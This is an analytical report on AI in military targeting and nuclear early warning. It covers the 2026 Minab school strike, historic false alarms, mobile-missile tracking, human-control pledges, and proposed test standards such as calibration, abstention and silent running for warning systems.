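On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026) reports at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports more than 170 dead.

The cause is fairly well established, though mostly from the accounts of anonymous officials. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

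AI's role in the school strike is much less clear. Klare reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the campaign's most important targets and help choose weapons for them. That shows only that the system was widely used. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still treated its role in the strike as an open question.

A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people. They said the compound was a "deliberate" target, meaning one that planners choose in advance, and had probably been on a list the military had built up over decades. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for computer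 vision to compare old and new pictures. Nobody could tell Albergotti whether they had asked.

Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public sources, including Iranian business listings, showed a school. Albergotti concludes that AI probably would not have made this mistake. That is plausible for software that compares pictures or searches the internet, but much less plausible for software that ranks targets from the military's own database.

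Later reporting described a larger role for Maven. Bloomberg reported that the system had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The two accounts are compatible with each other and with the March reports. If the database listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that listing could have led Maven to recommend it and a person to approve it.

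The Pentagon's official position is that Maven does not independently select or remove targets and that commanders decide on strikes (The Yeshiva World, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, 2026, citing another Bloomberg report). This tells us who made the decision, but not whether that person had what they needed to notice the error. The head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, has testified only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes nearby. In July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the investigation's findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. CNN has reported that the US ignored intelligence warnings before the strike. Central Command did not respond to The New Arab's request for comment (*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report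 reveals*).

A better explanation than haste is that the checks were not independent. Haste alone would not explain the error if the target had been on a list for years. If three reviewers each independently catch 80 per cent of errors, fewer than 1 per cent get past all three. If all three rely on the same outdated record, the second and third may add almost nothing. The reviewers needed a recent picture to compare with an old one, or a source outside the military's database.

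The changes made since the strike fit this explanation. The Yeshiva World describes dozens of them, which let Maven reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also uses more public information and has tightened its final review. But Maven still can't correct the official databases itself, so a person has to act on the inconsistencies it flags. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has meanwhile cut key civilian protection staff and has developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

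### The approval button

At a September 2026 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, witnesses questioned whether human approval proves human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. Someone supervising several systems at once may not recognise a wrong recommendation before it does harm. She said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

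Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that such speed makes it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a record that somebody pressed a button can't show whether they exercised that judgement.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged lawmakers to focus less on how autonomous a system is and more on how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions. Statistical models can produce very different outputs from nearly identical inputs, and investigators may be unable to work out why.

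This was testimony rather than an experiment. Of the three witnesses who spoke about control, two work on human rights or AI governance, so they were likely to stress the dangers. Still, the Minab case supports Mysyshyn's point about information. If the published accounts are right, the people who reviewed and approved that target did not know the fact that would have stopped the strike.

The final approval may also matter less than a much earlier choice about what level of confidence to accept. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that helps identify suspected militants, said that officers had only seconds to approve each target. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and that the results reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. An officer who reviews each name carefully will still approve the errors that the chosen level allows.

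An approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers are catching errors. If reviewers accept 99 per cent of a system's recommendations, the system may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped checking. Planting known errors among the recommendations would distinguish the two, because attentive reviewers would reject most of the planted errors. No armed force has published the results of such a test on a system in service.

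## Could faster warning make a crisis more dangerous?

Faster warning makes a crisis safer if leaders use the extra time to check the alarm, and more dangerous if they use it to act sooner. Their choice depends heavily on whether their forces could survive an attack, because a leader who expects to lose them by waiting has a strong reason not to wait. The danger is greatest with nuclear weapons, where leaders may have only minutes to decide. The evidence is thin, and consists mostly of a few false alarms, some calculations about missiles and satellites, and many arguments.

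### How better warning could calm a crisis

Suppose Norland needs 21 days to prepare an invasion, and its neighbour needs ten days to call up its reservists. If the neighbour notices the preparations on day 15, its army will be ready on day 25, four days too late. If it notices on day 5, it can spend six days checking and negotiating and still be ready in time. Norland's leaders can work this out too, so a surprise attack becomes less attractive to them.

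Better surveillance also makes agreements easier to verify. If Norland promised to keep its pontoon bridges in their depot, its neighbour could confirm this every clear morning and send some of its own troops home. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) argue in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that when governments can see how many nuclear weapons a rival has and how ready those weapons are, they have less reason to assume the worst and build more of their own.

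*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the optimistic argument that more accurate systems for nuclear attack warning would raise fewer false alarms. They would also miss fewer real attacks, which would make a first strike less likely to succeed. Chris McGuire, a former US official, argued in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI will be "hugely beneficial to our early warning systems" and that the limit on AI should apply to the decision to use nuclear weapons.

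These arguments assume that the warning is usually right, that leaders will use the extra time to wait, and that the country being watched won't feel threatened by the surveillance. The last assumption is a strong one, because images good enough to count a rival's missile launchers can also be used to target them.

### How it could make one worse

A fast system passes on false alarms as quickly as true ones. If a report that Norland's vehicle parks are empty takes a day to reach a minister, an analyst has time to find out that the vehicles are away on an exercise. If it takes ten minutes, the minister may hear about the empty vehicle parks before the analyst has found out about the exercise.

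Each side may also speed up in response to the other. Suppose the neighbour learns to mobilise in three days instead of ten. Norland's generals would face a ready army sooner, so they might keep more brigades ready to move in peacetime. The neighbour would then get less warning of a move and have to react faster still.

The danger is greater with missiles on trucks, because they survive by hiding. A government that thinks satellites can find its launchers may scatter them early in a crisis, or plan to fire them before it loses them. Scattering them is a sensible precaution, but it is also a classic indicator of an attack, so the opponent's software would flag it. Fetter and Sankaran point out that surveillance could add to the danger even if it can't follow launchers continuously. If it shows launchers about to leave their bases, the opponent may be tempted to strike before they go.

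*Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further, arguing that as nuclear weapons become easier to find and destroy, their owners move towards "hair-trigger alert". They must also take more ambiguous signs of attack seriously, which in effect lowers their threshold for acting.

This assumes that leaders believe the tracking works, have no other weapons that would survive an attack, and would rather fire early than risk losing their weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the risks of AI could instead make decision-makers more careful about where they rely on algorithms, including in early warning.

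The danger therefore varies from country to country. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that Russia and the United States keep some nuclear missiles ready to launch within minutes if warned of an attack. France does not have this policy. China and India have typically stored their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which gives them more time to discover a mistake.

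### From 14 minutes to two

The United States keeps the option of launching its silo-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. Its rules first require satellites to detect the heat of the enemy launches and ground radars to then detect the warheads. Specialists call this dual phenomenology. The two systems rely on different physical principles, so they are unlikely to make the same mistake.

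Fetter and Sankaran calculate how long the president would have to decide if Russia fired at the missile base at Minot, North Dakota, on a path that passes almost directly over a US radar in Greenland. The president must decide at least nine minutes before the first warhead lands. With an ordinary ballistic missile, that leaves 14 minutes after the radar confirms the attack. A hypersonic glide vehicle flies lower, so it would come into the radar's view nine minutes later. It would also arrive three minutes sooner, leaving the president two minutes.

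AI could save time in processing the signals and preparing the briefing, although it can't make the radar detect anything beyond the horizon. An extra minute would be valuable to someone with only two minutes to decide. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that states may instead automate their responses to react faster, and argues that they should use AI to create more time for accurate decisions.

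Another way to gain time is to stop waiting for radar. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that the United States might instead accept two infrared detections, one of the launch and one of the glide vehicle heating up in the atmosphere. Different satellites could make the two detections, but both would rely on heat, so they would be less independent than detections from a satellite and a radar.

Suppose a satellite system and a radar system each raise one false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes. If the alarms are independent, they will overlap about once in 26,000 years. If one in 100 of the satellite system's false alarms also sets off the radar system, they will overlap about once a century. Software that merges all the sensor data into a single assessment could link the alarms in this way, because one fault in the software could make both sources appear to agree.

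The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* argues that the Chinese armed forces' push for faster reactions and their attempts to fuse data from several sensors weaken the requirement for independent confirmation and increase the chance of a false alarm. Fetter and Sankaran assume that Russia can also launch on warning, but say it is unknown whether Russia requires radar confirmation.

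### 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off and missile crews went on higher alert. The attack was a simulation for testing and training that had got into the live warning system by mistake. Officers stopped the alarm within minutes by checking directly with the satellites and radars and finding that they had detected no missiles.

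An AI model given only the data shown on the screens would probably have made things worse. There is no training data from real nuclear attacks, so its developers would have had to train it on simulations, and it would probably have given this simulation a very high score. A program that compared the screens with the original sensor readings would have helped, but it would hardly have needed AI to do this.

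### 1983: five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, the alert came at the system's highest confidence level, and the rules required Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty, to report it up the chain of command at once. Petrov instead reported that the alert was a false alarm.

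According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), Petrov thought a real attack was unlikely to start with only five missiles, and he knew that the warning system was new and little tested. The Soviet Union had rushed it into service only months earlier (World Economic Forum, 2018). The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for the flame of a missile.

A modern image classifier might have recognised the sunlight if its training data included enough pictures of it from the same orbit. A system in its first months probably wouldn't have had enough, and the classifier might then have reported a launch with a high score, just as the old software did.

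Petrov's first reason came from his knowledge of strategy, not from the image. Suppose half of all false alarms would show five missiles or fewer, but only one real surprise attack in 100 would begin that way. Seeing so few missiles would then cut the odds of a real attack by a factor of 50. Developers could include such a rule, but only if someone thought of it beforehand.

The Irregular Warfare Center says a retaliatory strike would have been "almost certain" if Petrov had passed on the alert. That seems too strong. He could not order a launch himself, and his superiors could have waited to see whether the ground radars detected anything. But he spared them that decision at a very tense time, and a system that sent its alerts directly to the leadership would have bypassed the person who doubted it.

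### 1995: a real rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators detected it correctly, but its path at first resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Several minutes of tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

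AI could have helped most with this alarm. SIPRI's analysts write that predictive systems may do well at problems governed by physical laws, such as where a missile will land, but may fail at inferring intentions. A better estimate of the rocket's path might have ended the alarm a few minutes sooner. Software could also have matched the launch to Norway's notice, if anyone had entered it into the system. But a model that only compared the rocket's early flight with those of known missiles might have made a wrong identification seem more certain.

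In all three cases, a few minutes' wait or information from outside the system that raised the alarm showed that it was false. An AI stage would be most useful if it brought such information to the duty officer sooner, and most harmful if it replaced several separate sources with one score.

### How hard is it to find a missile on a truck?

Since at least 2018, the United States has been trying to use AI to anticipate the launch of nuclear-capable missiles and to track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere, in a secret research effort described in DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program*. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* argues that combining radar and optical images now threatens the survival of mobile launchers.

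Fetter and Sankaran find obstacles at each step of an attack. Optical satellites can see the ground only about 30 per cent of the time on average, because of darkness and cloud. Using hourly weather data for 2021, they found that four American submarine and bomber bases would all have been visible at once for only 64 hours that year.

Radar avoids that problem but needs many satellites. In 2007, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites would cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and could image a given area in one-metre detail only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Small commercial radar satellites now cost $5–10 million each. Each covers roughly a hundredth of the area that a large one would have, but hundreds or thousands of them could image the ground almost continuously.

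The software must then recognise the launcher. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that fitted inside a vehicle that looked identical to an ordinary articulated lorry. Hundreds of thousands of these lorries were on Soviet roads, and nobody could have told the missile vehicle from the others in a satellite image. Armies may also save their best decoys for a war, so an attacker can't fully test its software in peacetime.

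A launcher that the software has found can still drive away during the 20 to 40 minutes a long-range ballistic missile takes to arrive. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour travels 20 kilometres in half an hour. If it can leave the road, it could be anywhere in an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres by then. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that destroying one launcher would take up to a dozen nuclear warheads if it had to stay on a single road, and several dozen if it could choose between roads. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive new coordinates in flight, because an enemy might interfere with the messages.

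An attacker would also have to destroy nearly all the launchers at once. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is about 35 per cent if the other side has ten launchers, and about 1.5 per cent if it has 40. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* adds that the attacker would have to find and destroy the nuclear submarines at the same time, and prevent the other side from launching on warning.

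Large and varied arsenals are therefore likely to remain fairly secure in the near term, as SIPRI also concludes, while the smaller ones of India, North Korea and Pakistan may become more vulnerable. Even so, SIPRI's analysts think that China's nuclear build-up is probably due in part to worries about advanced American conventional weapons. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) had warned of such a reaction, since building more missiles is one way to offset a rival's better tracking. A government could respond this way even if it overestimates its rival's AI.

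### Labelled pictures for everyone

In the days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, MizarVision, a private Chinese AI company with fewer than 200 employees, posted satellite images of American forces across the Middle East. The posts gave the public the kind of warning that once came only from intelligence agencies. According to NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell*, labels in Chinese identified types of aircraft and missile defences and gave precise locations. One set of images showed F-22 fighters at an air base in Israel.

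Another image showed American aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia before an Iranian strike there. Aviation Week later confirmed the presence of more than a dozen aircraft, Aris (2026) reports in *China’s high quality commercial satellites images upend the space-based intelligence balance*.

It is less certain that the images helped Iran aim. Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* relays an ABC News report of 5 April in which US defence intelligence said the images had helped. To Vima reported that it could not be determined whether or how Iran was using Chinese images. In July, the French institute Ifri (2026) wrote only that MizarVision's images might have contributed. It also relayed a Financial Times report that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had bought a Chinese satellite in late 2024 for about $37 million. If so, Iran may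 have had little need for MizarVision's public posts.

Satellite images of the war kept appearing despite restrictions on American companies. To Vima reported that one US satellite operator withheld pictures of the conflict zone indefinitely at the government's request. Another, Vantor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it limits requests for images of areas where American and allied forces are operating. Planet said that MizarVision was not a client and that the images MizarVision posted during the war had not come from Planet's satellites.

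Publishing such labels makes secrecy harder to keep, even if the pictures were already on sale, because somebody who has never seen an F-22 from above can read the word next to it. An army that wants to surprise its enemy must now hide from companies as well as from the enemy's own satellites. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* reports that militaries are learning new ways to fool them. An army that is only preparing to defend itself also becomes easier to see.

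Public labels also change how governments signal to each other. They can make a threat more believable by revealing a build-up, or show that a promise is genuine by revealing a withdrawal. But leaders lose some control over when the information comes out. In 1962, President Kennedy had six days to consider the missiles in Cuba before he told the public. If a company had posted labelled pictures of them on the first day, he would have had to decide what to do while the public demanded a response, and Khrushchev would have known that the missiles had been discovered.

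A wrong label could do harm too. If software labelled tanker aircraft as bombers, the picture might spread around the world before an analyst corrected the label. An intelligence agency can withdraw a mistaken report from the few people who received it, but a company that deletes a post cannot delete the copies other people have made.

### What governments have promised about human control

Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly said they intend to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to SIPRI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this for the United States and China. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call China's agreement a valuable first step. They also write that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, which concentrates on planning,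 intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution that is not legally binding. It demands human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies to that effect. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*.

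None of the nuclear-armed states voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The American, British and French governments objected that the text left out the potential benefits of AI, and Russia said the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The votes show that these states are reluctant to let other countries set the terms, but they aren't evidence that the states want machines to launch missiles.

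Talks in 2026 brought more statements but few details. The five-yearly review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. InDepthNews reports that negotiators had already dropped a passage on AI in nuclear command, which only Russia had opposed in earlier drafts. In September, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

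After President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would cover far more than nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it will work.

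The promises also lack a common meaning. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds no shared definition of "human control" or "human in the loop". A president who has two minutes to respond to a machine's alarm is still formally in control. Humans also had the final decision during the alarms of 1979, 1983 and 1995, so a promise limited to that decision would not have prevented them. The broader French and British commitment covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" the decision, which should include warning.

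In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), of the Arms Control Association, calls human control necessary but insufficient. He proposes regular reports on how armed forces use AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and automatic "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. He also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This last change would do most to limit the harm from a false alarm, since a leader who doesn't have to launch within minutes can wait to see whether any missiles arrive. It would also be among the hardest to agree on, because a country would first have to trust that enough of its weapons would survive an attack.

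## What should a system have to show before it is trusted with warning?

A warning system should have to pass harder tests as the decisions that rest on it become harder to reverse. An analyst can still open a picture that software has put in the wrong place in a queue, but there may be no time to correct an error that helps convince a president that missiles are on their way.

| Use | What an error can do | What the system should show first |
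|---|---|---|
| Sorting images that people will look at anyway | Delay a look by hours or days | Recall and precision on recent pictures, and spot checks of the pictures it ranked last |
| Alerting an analyst | Leave a build-up unexamined, or swamp the analyst with false alarms | The same, plus separate results for each season, sensor and region, reliable confidence scores, the ability to give no answer, and months of silent running |
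| Informing a head of government | Contribute to a needless mobilisation, or to a failure to prepare | The same, plus tests against deliberate deception, full logs, a rehearsed fallback, and confirmation from a source that shares neither data nor software with the system |

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *S. 4615* (2026), a bill on the US intelligence agencies, would similarly require the agencies to keep their AI tests "commensurate with the capabilities and impacts" of the systems.

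An approval should therefore name the use as well as the model. That use can change after approval. An agency may approve software to sort pictures because analysts will eventually look at them all. If the analysts later stop opening the bottom half of the queue, the software's sorting determines which pictures nobody sees. The software then needs the stricter tests, even though its code hasn't changed.

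### Requirements and tests

Most of the requirements follow from failures that have already happened or that researchers have produced in trials.

| Requirement | Failure it guards against | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Separate results by season, sensor and region | A detector that works in the desert and fails in snow | Report recall and false alarms for each combination |
| Calibration | A model that is right a quarter of the time at 90 per cent confidence | Compare the scores with how often the detections are right |
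| Abstention | A high score for an object the model has never met | Mix in unfamiliar pictures and count how often the system gives no answer |
| Resistance to deception | Decoys, misleading patterns and slow build-ups | Pay a separate team to fool it |
| Traceable data | Careless or poisoned labels | Trace a random sample of labels back to their origin |
| Logs | Errors that nobody can explain afterwards | Have an outsider reconstruct an old alert |
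| Monitoring and retesting | Gradual decline, or an update that breaks something | Repeat the tests after every change |
| Fallback | An outage that looks like a quiet week | Switch the system off without notice |

An average over all the test pictures can hide a condition in which the detector works poorly. Suppose testers show a tank detector 900 tanks in summer pictures and 100 in winter ones. If it finds 95 per cent of the summer tanks but only 30 per cent of the winter tanks, its overall recall is still 88.5 per cent.

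Four seasons, three kinds of sensor and five regions make 60 combinations, and testers will have no pictures for some of them. They should leave those results blank rather than fill them in with the average, as a supplier may be tempted to do. The agency should assume the system doesn't work in those conditions until somebody shows that it does.

### Does a score of 0.9 mean 90 per cent?

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Testers sort the detections into groups with similar scores, find the gap in each group between the average score and the share that were right, and then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

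expected calibration error = Σ (detections in the group / all detections) × |share right − average score|

In this invented test, a detector makes 1,000 detections.

| Average score in the group | Detections | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 400 | 80% | 15 points |
| 0.75 | 300 | 210 | 70% | 5 points |
| 0.55 | 200 | 110 | 55% | 0 points |

The error is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 9 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from the highest scores, which are most likely to trigger an alert. In the Air Force test described earlier, the gap was about 65 points.

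A low calibration error is necessary but easy to misread. The detector in the table was right 72 per cent of the time overall. If it had given every detection a score of 0.72, its calibration error would have been zero, but the scores would not have helped anyone tell correct detections from false ones. Errors can also cancel out. If detections with a score of 0.8 are right 90 per cent of the time in summer and 70 per cent in winter, a test with equal numbers of each will show perfect calibration at that score. Testers therefore also need to measure calibration separately for each condition.

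The base rate matters even more. Suppose half the pictures in a test contain pontoon trucks, and nine in ten of the pictures that score 0.9 contain them. In use, only one picture in 1,000 contains the trucks. The odds before looking at the score are 1 to 999, and a score of 0.9 multiplies them by nine, so the chance that trucks are present is only about 0.9 per cent. The same detector's score now overstates the chance by a factor of 100. Testers should check calibration on a stream of pictures in which targets are as rare as they will be in use, or at least correct for the difference.

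Hughes and colleagues list calibration among the techniques developers can use to manage uncertainty. A common method divides the network's raw numbers by a constant before turning them into shares. In the earlier example of the unfamiliar object, dividing by two would lower the score for "missile launcher" from 0.94 to 0.74. Developers choose the constant using pictures they already have, so the correction may be wrong in conditions those pictures don't cover, such as the first snow of a war.

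### When the system should give no answer

Even a well-calibrated detector should sometimes give no result. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) recommends that intelligence agencies adopt a set of principles from NIST, the US standards institute. One of these principles is that a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output.

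To test this, an agency could mix 1,000 ordinary pictures with 1,000 that differ from the training data, such as pictures from a new satellite or of vehicles the model wasn't trained on. Suppose the system gives no answer for 900 of the unfamiliar pictures and 50 of the ordinary ones. Testers should report both numbers, because a system that never answered would score perfectly on the unfamiliar pictures. They should also report how accurate it was on the 1,050 pictures it did answer. Someone other than the developers has to choose the unfamiliar pictures. Otherwise the developers can train the system to reject those particular kinds, and the test would show little about how it handles others.

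The system has to show the user when it abstains. If it abstains on a snowy airfield and the screen just shows no alert, the analyst will take it for a normal day. The screen should mark the airfield "not assessed", as it would if the airfield were under cloud. Then, even if the system abstains every day in February, the analyst at least knows that nobody is watching the airfield.

### Deception, data and logs

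Tests against deception need testers who are motivated to fool the system. The agency could give a separate team a budget for paint, nets and dummies, and a copy of the model, since an adversary might obtain one. The most useful result is how much effort the team needed. A detector that two people can fool in an afternoon with a tarpaulin is much weaker than one that takes 40 heated dummies to fool. A pass shows only that this team failed to fool the detector, and Norland may be more inventive and have more money.

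Testers can use archived data to check whether a system detects slow build-ups, so no real vehicles have to move. They take two years of counts from an airfield, add one more aircraft each month, and note when the first alert appears. If the force has doubled by then, the system's baseline adapts too fast.

Hughes and colleagues recommend documenting data in model cards, which are standard records of a model's training data, intended use and limitations. A card is only as reliable as the records behind it, so an auditor should pick labels at random and ask who drew each one, when, and from which picture. Sampling can still miss deliberate tampering. If someone has altered 300 labels in a million, an auditor has to check about 10,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one of them, and must then notice that it is wrong.

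A log should record the original picture, the model version, the threshold, the scores, the baseline, what the analyst saw on the screen, how long she looked and what she decided. The agency can test the log by asking someone who wasn't there to reconstruct a six-month-old alert from it. Running the same version on the same picture should produce the same boxes and scores. McMahon calls this property replicability. He says analysts who use a language model must also be able to open the source documents and recreate the finding.

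Investigators who could read such a log would know what the commander saw before the strike near Barisha, and whether reviewers compared old and new pictures of the school in Minab. The log should also cover pictures that produced no alert, because otherwise nobody can investigate a miss.

### After an update, and during an outage

Performance can decline even if nobody changes the software, because the world changes and the training data no longer matches it. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which models degraded over time in 91 per cent of cases. An agency can check for this by adding pictures with known contents to the daily stream and by having people examine a random sample of the pictures the system didn't flag.

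An updated detector is in effect a new one. It may find more tanks in snow and fewer in forests, so the agency should repeat every test before switching over and keep the old version ready. Running both versions side by side for a few weeks also shows how much the counts change because of the update alone. Without that check, a better detector could make Norland's airfield appear to gain six aircraft overnight.

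If testers reuse the same pictures after each update and developers see the results, the developers will tend to keep the changes that suit those pictures, and the scores will rise faster than real performance. Testers therefore need a set of pictures that the developers never see, and they need to replace it from time to time.

An outage is dangerous mainly because it can go unnoticed. One way to catch it is to feed the system a picture of a known object every hour and sound an alarm if no detection follows within a few minutes. The agency also needs a way to work without the software. The 60-hour searches in the Missouri experiment showed that analysts can't search everything by eye. A realistic fallback is to keep a short list of the places that matter most and have analysts keep practising searching them by eye. Switching the system off for a day without notice would show how much of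 the list they can cover.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a system has a probability p of raising a false alarm in each trial. The chance of getting through n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the testers see no false alarm, they can rule out, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, any value of p that would have made such a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The limit is where

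(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n.

To support a claim that false alarms occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 trials, a system needs about 30,000 trials without a false alarm. If each trial is a day of watching Norland, that takes 82 years. One false alarm raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

In the earlier calculation about rare attacks, an alarm was about as likely to be real as false once the false positive rate fell to 0.1 per cent a week. Demonstrating such a rate takes about 3,000 weeks without a false alarm, or 58 years of monitoring one country.

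Recall is harder still to demonstrate, because the trials have to be real events. A system with a true recall of 95 per cent would find n events in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 59. The table gives the number of events needed to support each of several claims.

| Claimed recall is at least | Events needed with no miss | Events needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
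| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

By this standard, the 2020 missile-site detector that kept all 16 known sites on its list showed only that its recall was above about 83 per cent. A warning system that correctly predicted all of three invasions would have shown recall above about 37 per cent. Fewer than 59 comparable invasions have occurred in the age of satellite imagery, and those differ so much that few analysts would call them repeated trials of the same thing.

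These formulas assume independent trials, but pictures are seldom independent. A hangar shadow that looks like an aircraft on Monday will probably look like one on Tuesday. Thirty thousand pictures of ten airfields taken in a single summer may therefore provide only as much evidence as a few hundred independent trials.

The trial also has to match the claim. A supplier might report testing 30,000 small tiles without a false detection, which supports a false detection rate of under 1 in 10,000 tiles. If one day's pictures of Norland contain a million tiles, that rate would still allow up to 100 false detections. To support a claim of 95 per cent recall in each of 60 combinations of season, sensor and region, the system would have to detect 59 targets without a miss in every combination, or 3,540 in all.

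The same arithmetic applies to spot checks of unflagged pictures. If analysts open 300 at random and find no targets, up to 1 per cent of the rest could still contain one, or as many as 1,000 in every 100,000.

### What can stand in for 59 invasions?

An agency can test the parts of the system on real data, even if it can't test the whole. Pontoon trucks leave their depots far more often than armies cross rivers, so testers can collect 59 departures and count how many the system catches. They can also time how long an alert takes to reach the right desk. If a warning depends on four steps that each work 95 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, all four will work about 81 per cent of the time. But the failures may cluster, since snow can make the truck detector and the tent detector fail on the same day. The larger weakness is that testing the parts shows only whether the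 system can detect the trucks moving, not whether it can tell an attack from a bluff.

Exercises can test the parts of the system together. Norland's September manoeuvres provide a test for false alarms that the agency doesn't have to stage. The system should report that many vehicles have moved and that they do so every September. The agency's country can also have its own army stage a build-up to measure how soon the system detects it. But those soldiers use their own equipment rather than Norland's and have less reason to hide, and the analysts usually know that an exercise is under way.

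Software can simulate any number of invasions. It can paste vehicles into real pictures of snow or forest, or generate thousands of sequences in which Norland prepares in a different order. This makes simulation an easy way to find weaknesses, but it is much weaker evidence that a system works, because 59 simulated invasions from one team all reflect that team's idea of an invasion. A detector may also learn to recognise faint traces that the image software leaves, and then do worse on real trucks.

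Silent running probably comes closest to a fair trial. The system processes live pictures for a year or more and stores its alerts in a sealed record, while analysts work as before without seeing them. Afterwards, testers compare what the system and the analysts found, and when. The trial includes real weather, rare targets and quiet weeks, and because the record is sealed, nobody can drop an alert that turned out wrong.

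A year-long silent trial covers only 52 weeks, so even if it produces no false alarms for a country, the true false-alarm rate there could be as high as about 6 per cent a week. There will probably be no attack to detect during the trial. Testers have to treat the analysts' findings as correct, so a build-up that both the analysts and the system miss won't count as an error for either. The trial also can't show how analysts will behave once they can see the alerts, which is when automation bias begins. The agency has to decide beforehand who may open the sealed alerts, because a true alarm could otherwise go unread until the annual review.

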